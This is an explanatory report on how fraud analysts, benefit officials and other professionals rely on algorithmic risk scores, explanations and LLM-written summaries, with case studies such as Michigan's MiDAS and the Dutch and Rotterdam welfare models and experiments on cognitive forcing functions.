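With the score, the analysts were faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, barely better than a coin toss. The evidence for this drop was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.08). Explanations appeared to restore some of the lost accuracy, though the differences from the score alone could be due to chance.

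The explanation tools also produced different results. On average, SHAP and LIME had only 41% of their listed inputs in common for the same payment. One input appeared in about 90% of LIME's lists, which may be why the analysts liked LIME least.

The low accuracy is hard to interpret because half the payments in the artificial sample were fraudulent. Analysts who are used to seeing mostly honest customers will approve most payments, which guarantees many mistakes on such a sample. The three analysts approved 77% of the payments that all of them judged.

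### The same analysts with a realistic share of fraud

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with the same three analysts, using payments they had not seen. This time about 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real review band, and the analysts could escalate a payment as they would at work. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments. Five conditions matched those of 2021. In the other two, the analysts saw sham explanations, which listed either randomly chosen inputs or irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

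The score now raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% and cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds. The analysts caught about 49% of frauds with or without the score, but with it they refused 12% of honest payments instead of 18.7%.

Most of the time saved with the score came from analysts escalating fewer payments, which is only an advantage if they could judge the extra payments themselves. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for every escalated payment to account for the senior analyst's work, and the score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%. The penalty therefore added about 35 seconds to the average time per payment without the score and 13 seconds with it. Excluding the penalty, the analysts took roughly 44 seconds per payment without the score and 38 with it.

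The different share of fraud does not fully explain the reversal. If the analysts had caught frauds and refused honest customers at their 2021 rates in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the time without the score and 72% with it, so the score would still have looked harmful. The rest of the reversal may come from chance, since the first experiment had only 200 payments in each of these conditions, or from a change in how the analysts used the score.

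The 82.2% accuracy is also lower than the roughly 85% that someone would achieve by approving every payment in the band without looking.

### What each mistake costs the merchant

Approving everything scores well on accuracy because accuracy treats a missed fraud and a refused customer as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a measure called percent dollar regret instead. It is the revenue that wrong decisions lose, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Four quantities go into it:

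- α = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the payment.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly refused customer does not complete the purchase some other way.
- λ = 3 is the value of the customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the payment.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that a wrongly refused customer never comes back.

Refusing an honest payment therefore costs β + δλ = 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving one brings in 1 + λ = 4 times its value. If *v* is the value of a payment,

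percent dollar regret = (0.8 × sum of *v* over refused honest payments + 3 × sum of *v* over missed frauds) / (4 × sum of *v* over all honest payments)

(Amarasinghe and colleagues print α as −3. That would make missed frauds reduce the regret, so the formula needs the positive number.)

Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, of which eight are honest and two fraudulent. If she refuses one honest customer and misses one fraud, she loses $80 + $300 = $380 out of a possible $3,200, a regret of 11.9%. If she approves everything, she misses both frauds and the regret is $600 / $3,200, or 18.8%. If she catches both frauds but refuses two honest customers, the regret is $160 / $3,200, or 5%. Her accuracy is 80% in all three cases because she makes two mistakes in each.

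The same costs determine when she should refuse a payment. If the chance of fraud is *p*, approving costs 3*p* on average and refusing costs 0.8(1 − *p*), so refusing is better when

*p* > 0.8 / (0.8 + 3) ≈ 0.21

The same rule sets the threshold for a sepsis alert, with harm to patients in place of money. Payments in the review band have an average 15% chance of being fraudulent, which is below the threshold, so the analyst should approve a payment unless it looks more suspicious than usual. If a missed fraud cost 5 times the payment instead of 3 times, the threshold would fall to 14%, and she should refuse the average payment.

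The costs are rough estimates. Amarasinghe and colleagues had no data on how often refused customers pay some other way, so they assumed that half of them do, and they based the cost of a missed fraud on what the analysts told them. The other values they tried would put the refusal threshold anywhere from about 5% to 62%. No combination of values produced a significant difference in regret between the conditions, so the comparison seems robust, but an analyst would get very different instructions depending on which values her employer believed. In interviews, the analysts said that managers often change their goals, for example during the Black Friday sales.

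By this measure, the analysts did better than the simple policies. Refusing every payment gives a regret of 20%, and approving every payment gives about 13%, if fraudulent payments are worth as much on average as honest ones. The analysts' regret was 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score mainly helped them avoid refusing honest customers, which costs less than approving fraud.

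### Explanations that raised confidence

The explanations took time to read and did not improve the analysts' decisions in the second experiment. The times in the table include the penalty for escalated payments.

| Shown with the payment data | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time | Percent dollar regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
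| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Score and random inputs | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations than with the score alone. None of the genuine explanations significantly changed accuracy or regret, and the sham explanations did about as well by these measures. Analysts using LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, because they approved more payments and missed more frauds.

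The analysts could tell good explanations from sham ones, and rated the information as much poorer when the explanations were sham. Yet they escalated no more payments than usual, although people who doubt their information would be expected to escalate more. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. A bank that chose its explanation tool by how confident analysts felt would have picked LIME, which had the highest regret in this experiment.

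Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the same signs of fraud as the analysts do, so the explanations only gave them more to read. Explanations may also be less useful in the review band, where the model is unsure. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) propose another reason, that signs of fraud often matter only in combination, which a list of separate contributions hides. They suggest that explanations using rules that combine several inputs might work better, but they did not test this.

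In the interviews, the three analysts described different ways of handling the explanations. One said the explanations could point to data worth a closer look, if they kept making sense. Another would stop using explanations that did not make sense, which saved time. The third read the explanations carefully and double-checked them, but expected to work faster as trust grew. These are sensible ways to treat an unfamiliar system, but a short experiment may end before the benefits appear.

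### How much three analysts can show

Both experiments used the same three analysts, who were the only ones the merchant had. The results therefore describe the merchant's own operation fairly well, but they can't show how analysts elsewhere would respond. Testing thousands of payments does not solve this, because the same three people reviewed them all. Amarasinghe and colleagues did check that their main results held after adjusting for differences between the three.

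The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, always working without the score first, so they may have become faster because of practice rather than the score. Practice accounts less convincingly for the higher accuracy in the second experiment, since nobody told the analysts which of their decisions were wrong. The order also affects the comparison between explanations, because SHAP came first and the sham explanations last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore the lists.

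The experiment found no significant difference, but explanations may still have an effect. The analysts caught about 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with genuine explanations. With 15% fraud, 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds, so a gap of that size could be chance or a real and costly effect. The experiment is better evidence against a large benefit from explanations than against moderate harm.

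Neither experiment recorded the analysts' own verdict on a payment before they saw its score, so the results show whether the score helped on average but not whether the analysts followed it in the right cases.

### Showing similar past cases

An explanation that lists inputs shows an analyst why the model raised an alert, but she needs to know whether the alert is justified. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) found no significant improvement when people processed alerts with SHAP explanations. The explanations influenced participants' reasoning, but the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

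Their second paper of that year, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), describes a different approach, in which the software shows the analyst similar past payments with known outcomes. It plots these payments around the new alert. Similar payments appear closer together, and the colour of each point shows whether the payment was fraudulent. If most of the nearest points represent honest payments, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

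The software needs a way to measure how similar two payments are. Two payments may match in everything except the amount, but if the model treats amounts above $10,000 differently, it may have scored them for different reasons. Weerts and colleagues therefore also compared payments by their SHAP values, so that two payments count as similar if the same inputs moved their scores in the same way. This usually worked better than comparing the raw data.

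They first tested the display on simulated users, who give more weight to closer cases. Suppose the three nearest cases are a fraud at distance 1 and honest payments at distances 2 and 4. Weighting each by one over its distance gives the fraud a weight of 1 and the honest payments 0.5 and 0.25, so the simulated user's confidence that the alert is a fraud is 1 / 1.75, or 57%. A user who ignored the distances would have 33% confidence. On fraud data from a major Dutch bank, confidence calculated this way usually ranked alerts better than the model's score did, but it typically needed about 20 or more nearest cases. On one of three public datasets, it generally did worse than the model's score.

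Four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, then tried the display and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Weerts and colleagues did not measure whether the display improved the analysts' decisions. The simulated results show that it contains useful information, but real analysts may not use that information the way the simulation assumed. Still, the analysts in the later merchant experiment asked for something similar, a way to see how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments.

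### Refused payments leave no answer

Showing past cases works only if their outcomes are known, and it is seldom clear whether a refused payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision itself determines which outcomes become known.

The rates from the second experiment give an idea of its size. Suppose analysts with the score review 1,000 payments, 150 of them fraudulent, and escalate none.

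| | Fraudulent | Honest | What the merchant learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 76 | 748 | Most frauds, once cardholders dispute them |
| Refused | 74 | 102 | Little or nothing |

The analysts make 178 mistakes, but the merchant will probably hear about only the 76 frauds they miss. In the records, the analysts therefore appear too lenient and never too strict, even though they refuse more honest customers than fraudsters.

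The records are just as one-sided about the model, since they show scores that were too low but hardly ever scores that were too high. An analyst could therefore follow its false alarms for years without losing trust in it. Nobody gets to check the 3.2% of payments that the software rejects automatically either.

Tax and colleagues describe two further gaps in the records. Investigators miss some frauds, which are then counted as honest payments. Reports of fraud also arrive late, and by then the fraudsters may have changed their methods, because they learn from refused attempts what to avoid. An analyst may therefore be wrong to trust the model on current fraud, even if that trust was justified for last month's.

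The standard remedy is a control group, a small random share of payments that the merchant always approves, regardless of what the model predicts or an analyst thinks. Their outcomes show how often payments the model flags as suspicious turn out to be legitimate. This means the merchant knowingly lets some fraud through.

A cheaper option is to choose more carefully which doubtful payments to approve. Under the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, approving a payment that the merchant should refuse costs an extra 3*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*) times its value on average, where *p* is the probability of fraud. For a $100 payment, that is $15 if the chance of fraud is 25% and $262 if it is 90%. Tax and colleagues discuss methods that favour payments with a low expected cost or high uncertainty. But a merchant that tests only borderline payments will learn little about its most confident refusals,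 where the model's errors would go unnoticed longest.

Selective labels may also affect the two experiments, which used past payments from the merchant's records. If the merchant refused some of these payments at the time, their labels may reflect somebody's judgement instead of a known outcome.

### Case summaries written by language models

These experiments used payments from late 2019 and gave explanations as short lists. Some banks now have a language model turn such lists into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules. These are people who receive stolen money in their accounts and quickly pass it on. Boosted trees score each customer using 280 inputs, and SHAP identifies the ten that mattered most. A language model then summarizes the "red flags" for the bank's three full-time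 analysts.

In the system's first month of use, the analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month. These figures imply about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from about 129.

Unlike the merchant's analysts, OCBC's analysts review the customers the model rates as most suspicious. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts have time for about 100. With cases selected this way, an analyst who confirmed every alert would usually be right, so a high confirmation rate is little evidence of how carefully the analysts check.

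The 89% also depends on the analysts' verdicts, which they reached after seeing the model's score and summary. If a persuasive summary led them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule, the measured success rate would rise. The bank uses confirmed cases to retrain the model, so the mistake could influence later scores. Police seizure orders provide some of the training labels and are more independent, but they do not determine the 89%.

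The analysts said the summaries took less effort than the SHAP charts they had seen in earlier versions, and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries made decisions faster or more accurate. The rise from 61% to 89% doesn't show whether they did, because the bank introduced the summaries in the same system as the new model that replaced the rules.

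The summaries also contain errors. Evaluators rated the language model that OCBC chose 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The three models they tested sometimes overstated an input's contribution, by as much as ten times, or misstated what a ratio of incoming to outgoing money meant. All 20 alerts in the evaluation concerned confirmed mules, so it can't show what happens when the detection model wrongly flags a customer and the language model, as instructed, still writes up the red flags.

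Claims about saving time need similar care. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents software that drafts the reports banks file about suspected money laundering. Six experienced investigators rated the drafts, and the paper reports "Time Savings (61%)". This figure is their average rating of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, converted to a percentage, so even the lowest possible rating would have appeared as a 20% saving. Nobody timed the investigators with and without the drafts.

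*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 publications on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three contained evidence from the people who would use the systems. None gave clear figures for the time or cost of each decision, and none checked whether the models' confidence matched how often they were right. Gabani did the survey alone and warns that it is not exhaustive. Banks may also keep results private to avoid helping fraudsters.

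A better-designed study comes from a neighbouring field. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), 14 analysts at two Chinese securities regulators checked companies' claims about their use of AI. Those randomly assigned to receive AI-generated evidence reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the false claims and worked 43.1% faster, with no significant increase in false alarms. The feature they found most useful was the assessment of individual claims, which is easier to check than a verdict on a whole document. But the comparison group had only standard tools, so the study can't separate the effect of the written evidence from that of the AI's verdict.

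OCBC could separate the two by showing the score on every alert and the summary on a random half. It would also need to establish who was really a mule without relying on the verdicts of analysts who had read the summaries.

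## Benefit fraud and officials who act on a risk flag

A public agency that wrongly accuses someone of benefit fraud may take away the money she lives on, and she has no other agency to turn to. When a merchant wrongly refuses a payment, it loses a sale, but the customer can usually pay some other way.

Because the agency bears little of this harm itself, it can easily leave it out when deciding how many people to investigate. Suppose an investigation takes €200 of staff time and recovers €2,000 if the official finds an overpayment. Counting only its own money, the agency gains from every investigation with more than a 10% chance of a finding. Now suppose an investigation does €1,000 of harm to someone who has broken no rule, perhaps because her benefit stops while it lasts. With that harm included, an investigation is worthwhile only if the chance of a finding, *p*, satisfies

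2,000*p* > 200 + 1,000(1 − *p*)

which means *p* > 0.4. These figures are invented, but they show how two agencies with the same model could flag very different numbers of people.

Agencies may also misjudge how much claimants trust such software. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when they were paid to guess accurately. A hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

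An official may have less information than a fraud analyst, who sees the payment data along with the score. Sometimes the official gets only a name on a list. An investigation can also find a broken rule even if the flag was meaningless, because benefit rules are complicated and many people break one by mistake. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, about 21% of the welfare recipients whom Rotterdam selected at random for investigation had broken some rule. Random flags would therefore seem correct about one time in five, which is often enough for an official to trust them.

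### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan Public (2011) reported that the state's auditor had criticised the unemployment office for missing overpayments and fraud, and estimated that fraud and mistakes had cost $260 million. The agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in late 2013. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015.

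MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported with those employers reported. Some errors arose because the agency averaged wages over each quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. She truthfully reports no earnings for those eight weeks. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every week of her claim.

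Smaller mismatches could also lead to an accusation. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report a weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week. MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. She learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

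In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants suing in federal court said that MiDAS sent an online questionnaire to people it suspected of fraud and found them guilty if they did not answer within ten days. Many had stopped claiming benefits by then and no longer checked their accounts, so the system handled every step of their cases, from the first suspicion to the finding of guilt.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed many of the fraud findings. The figures for cases with staff involvement come from its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

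| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 (by May 2017) | 47.5% |

In these cases MiDAS made the decisions itself and advised nobody, so the 93% is not evidence about how people respond to advice from a decision support system.

The 47.5% is more relevant because staff had some part in those findings, and nearly half were still wrong. The comparison does not establish that staff involvement halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Claimants who answered their questionnaires may have been both more likely to get a person's attention and easier to judge. "Some" involvement could also range from reading the file carefully to clicking a mouse. A reversal does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing,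 because an honest mistake can cause an overpayment without being fraud.

Wage averaging played a part in 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement. An official who saw only the weekly average could not have noticed the problem, but could have found it by asking the employer for the weekly pay records. The state auditor's 2016 report, covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), also found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them. A claimant who does not know what the accusation is can't point out such a mistake either.

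Gongwer, a political news service, pointed out that for a long time the state did not say whether MiDAS had malfunctioned or had worked as intended. Bridge Michigan later described the system as designed to operate without human oversight. The averaging also looks more like a rule somebody chose than a computer fault.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a 2017 court settlement made the change binding. In January 2024 a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people whom the system had falsely accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

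### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, kept officials in the process. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that in 2013 the authority adopted a "risk classification model" with self-learning elements to identify applicants who seemed likely to submit inaccurate claims. The model's inputs included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

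Being on a fraud blacklist also raised a parent's score in the childcare system, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that the list held about a quarter of a million people. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, and nobody could get off it. An unchecked rumour could therefore reach an official as a high risk score from a computer, which looks like much better evidence.

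Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International, did not learn why the model had given those scores. They could ask parents for contracts and receipts, which might reveal missing paperwork but not whether the original suspicion had any basis. Meanwhile, the authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the system had selected. It also interpreted the law so strictly that an official following instructions could make a parent repay the whole benefit for failing to document a small part of the costs, which could ruin the family financially. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019.

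It is unclear how much of the harm the model caused, because the authority also selected parents in other ways. Some of the discrimination came directly from people, and removing the model would not have ended it. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found the tax office had instructed staff to use nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk. NL Times' *Investigation launched into ethnic profiling at Dutch Tax Authority* mentions an employee who had a spreadsheet with parents' second nationality.

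A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and said the authorities had hidden information from parliament. The government resigned in early 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax office. But the regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the inquiry and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

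### Rotterdam's welfare model

Much more is known about how Rotterdam's model worked, because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the model and accidentally disclosed the training data. The model consisted of 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine questions. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and neighbourhood, as well as caseworkers' subjective comments, some about a person's appearance. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year.

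The officials who carried out these investigations may never have seen the score. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the model determines only whom the city invites, and the investigating official follows the same procedure for everyone without knowing whether the model or a random draw selected the person. The city wrote this assessment after it had stopped using the old model, while it was developing a successor. If the assessment also describes earlier practice, officials could not have been deferring to a score when they judged a case.

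The investigations could still be harsh. Some involved only bank statements or proof of address, but in others investigators visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes, presumably to find out how many people lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts and demands for large repayments.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, about 315 of every 1,000 flagged people had broken a rule, compared with 210 of every 1,000 people picked at random. The city would have to investigate 1,500 people at random to find 315 violations, so the model could spare 500 people an investigation. This is the best argument for the model, and the city's assessment makes much the same point. But 685 of the 1,000 flagged people would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell,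 an AI ethicist who reviewed the model for Lighthouse Reports, called its overall performance "essentially random guessing."

Lighthouse Reports then tested which characteristics raised the score. To test gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people who spoke it well, and that a migrant mother was more than 5 times as likely as a single Dutch man.

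These ratios do not prove that the model made more mistakes about women or migrants. The reporters did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not check whether the groups the model flagged more often also broke the rules more often. Even with those outcomes, the answer would have been uncertain, because the city had selected many of the people in the training data non-randomly.

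Some investigations followed anonymous tips, while others targeted a theme, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose tips lead to a finding in 50% of cases and themed investigations in 25%, for men and women alike. If the city investigates 100 women, 80 because of tips and 20 because of a theme, it finds 40 + 5 = 45 violations. If it investigates 100 men, 20 because of tips and 80 because of a theme, it finds 10 + 20 = 30. A model trained on these records could learn that women are one and a half times as risky as men, although the groups differ only in how the city chose them.

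About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. The label did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so the model could not learn to tell them apart. Age affected the score more than any other input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset would have included about 880.

The city had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but did not use it. In its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the lack of any traceable record of the ethical choices behind the model. It also found that people could not tell what part an algorithm had played in their invitation, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

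Rotterdam stopped using the model that year and went back to random selection. It planned to train the successor only on people it had investigated at random, which would avoid the problem with tips and themes, but later paused development, according to an answer from Gemeente Rotterdam to its council.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted outsiders and tested the model for bias before using it on real applicants. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical blog post, describes Smart Check as an "explainable boosting machine", a type of readable model. It had 15 inputs, none of which the city considered sensitive.

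Early tests showed bias against migrants and men, so the city reweighted the training data. Reweighting makes some records count more than others. If half the migrants in the records broke a rule but only a quarter of the other people did, developers can give the migrants' violations less weight until the two weighted shares match. The model is then less likely to rate migrants as risky.

In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of what happened next. A project page from the Rainforest Journalism Fund says that some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried the model on real applications. The Digital Speaker reports that the bias had reversed and the model now unfairly targeted women and Dutch nationals. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

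Reweighting balances the groups in past records, but new applicants can differ from the people in those records. Even an interpretable model can therefore pass a fairness test before launch and fail it afterwards.

Amsterdam's pilot ended differently from the other cases because the city had decided to measure the results before relying on the model, whereas Michigan learned its system's error rate only after accusing tens of thousands of people.

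### Experiments with citizens and civil servants

In three experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands defer to algorithms in public decisions. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence they could see. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed that a human expert had.

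| Participants | Number | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | Selective adherence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Citizens | 904 | No | Yes |
| Civil servants | 1,345 | No | No |

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this by varying the teachers' ethnic background. In the experiment with 904 citizens, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency was about equally strong whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

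The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about, or the result among citizens may have been due to chance. Repeating the study with civil servants in a country without such a scandal would help to distinguish between these explanations.

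The experiments found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not follow an algorithm more than an expert. Because all participants received advice, the experiments do not show whether they followed either one the right amount. Participants could also see evidence against the prediction. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare applications did not know what the score was based on, so it was much harder for them to find a reason to reject the score.

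*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, suggests that professionals use AI advice mainly to confirm what they already believe. The officers followed a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these matched their intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officials who behave this way could catch some of a biased model's errors, but not those that match their own prejudices, and they would also reject a fair model's advice when it contradicted those prejudices.

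### Deference or organisational pressure

The harm in Michigan, at the Dutch tax authority and in Rotterdam came more from the organisations' decisions than from officials trusting a computer too much. Over 20,000 of Michigan's reviewed findings involved no official. The Dutch tax authority decided to suspend benefits before an investigation was complete, to demand full repayment for small gaps and to treat nationality as a warning sign. If Rotterdam's account is right, officials there who did not know about the model would have carried out the same home visits.

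Political pressure mostly pushed these agencies to find more fraud. Michigan's auditor had criticised the unemployment agency for the fraud it missed, and Amnesty International describes how Dutch enforcement grew harsher as welfare fraud became a prominent political issue. Like a fraud analyst, an official at one of these agencies probably hears more about the fraud she misses than about the honest people she accuses, so she may act on a doubtful flag even if she has little trust in the model.

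However, the evidence does not rule out that individual officials deferred to the flag. Nobody recorded what Michigan's staff thought about a case before they saw the flag, so some of the findings the agency later reversed may have come from people who believed the computer. Pressure can also cause deference, because an official with too many files has less time to check each one. The experiments with teachers had no backlog and no supervisor who counted fraud findings, so they can't show how the teachers would have behaved under that pressure. The cases are also known because they went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how officials usually treat a risk flag.

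An agency that already investigates some people at random could measure how a risk flag affects officials' findings. It would tell officials that a randomly chosen half of these people were high-risk and say nothing about the rest. If officials reported more violations among those labelled high-risk, the label would have caused the difference. The experiment would mislead officials and expose some claimants to undeserved suspicion, so the agency would have to review every finding before changing anyone's benefit.

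## Interface changes and training meant to correct reliance

An organisation whose staff follow bad advice can change the interface or train the staff, but either remedy may simply make people follow all advice less. Suppose a nurse disagrees with a system in 100 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them. She accepts its recommendation 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so she accepts 48 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones. A new on-screen warning then lowers her acceptance rate to 40%. Her over-reliance falls by a third, from 12 wrong recommendations accepted to 8, but she also accepts only 32 right ones instead of 48, so the warning causes 16 mistakes while preventing 4.

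Lowering reliance on all advice makes sense if people follow a poor system too often. If the system is good, a remedy has to help them tell right advice from wrong. Most evidence on whether remedies do this comes from people outside the relevant profession. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that pushes a person to think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to the checklists and "time-outs" that doctors and pilots use to interrupt quick judgements.

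Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people form a general impression of the system and act on that, rarely weighing each recommendation, and that an explanation may only make the system seem more competent.

In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

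| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but did not eliminate it. On meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI still did far better than people who had AI and a forcing step. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

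Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a loss when the AI was right must have roughly offset the gain when it was wrong. The averages imply that people's accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That loss is much smaller than the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong, which suggests that people did more than become generally warier, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a system that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by about 4 points. This calculation is rough because the difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

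Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Buçinca and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong advice when using the designs they liked less and trusted less. A bank that chose its interface by asking analysts which they preferred could pick the one that leads them to rely most on wrong advice. A 30-second wait would also take up half of the minute or so that a fraud analyst has for a payment.

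The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For people who enjoy such work less, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

### Working radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested one forcing step with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet health company Mars. They examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them.

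When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing the flag. The next table covers the findings radiologists are least likely to disagree on, so the correct answers are most dependable.

| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
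| Radiologist answered first | 94% | 66% |

When radiologists answered before seeing the AI's advice, wrong advice misled them somewhat less, but they also benefited less from correct advice. They seem to have relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% when the AI's advice was shown from the start and 90% when the radiologists answered first, while the AI alone reached 94%. Answering first gains little when the AI is more accurate than the person using it, though it could be valuable with a worse model.

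The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers that the AI contradicted, so they were as reluctant to change their minds as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study.

Radiologists who answered first took about as long as the others, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that a study of 19 people could not have detected a modest difference. Those who answered first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Disagreement with the AI is a good reason to ask a colleague, so a hospital that introduces this step may also need a rule about when to ask.

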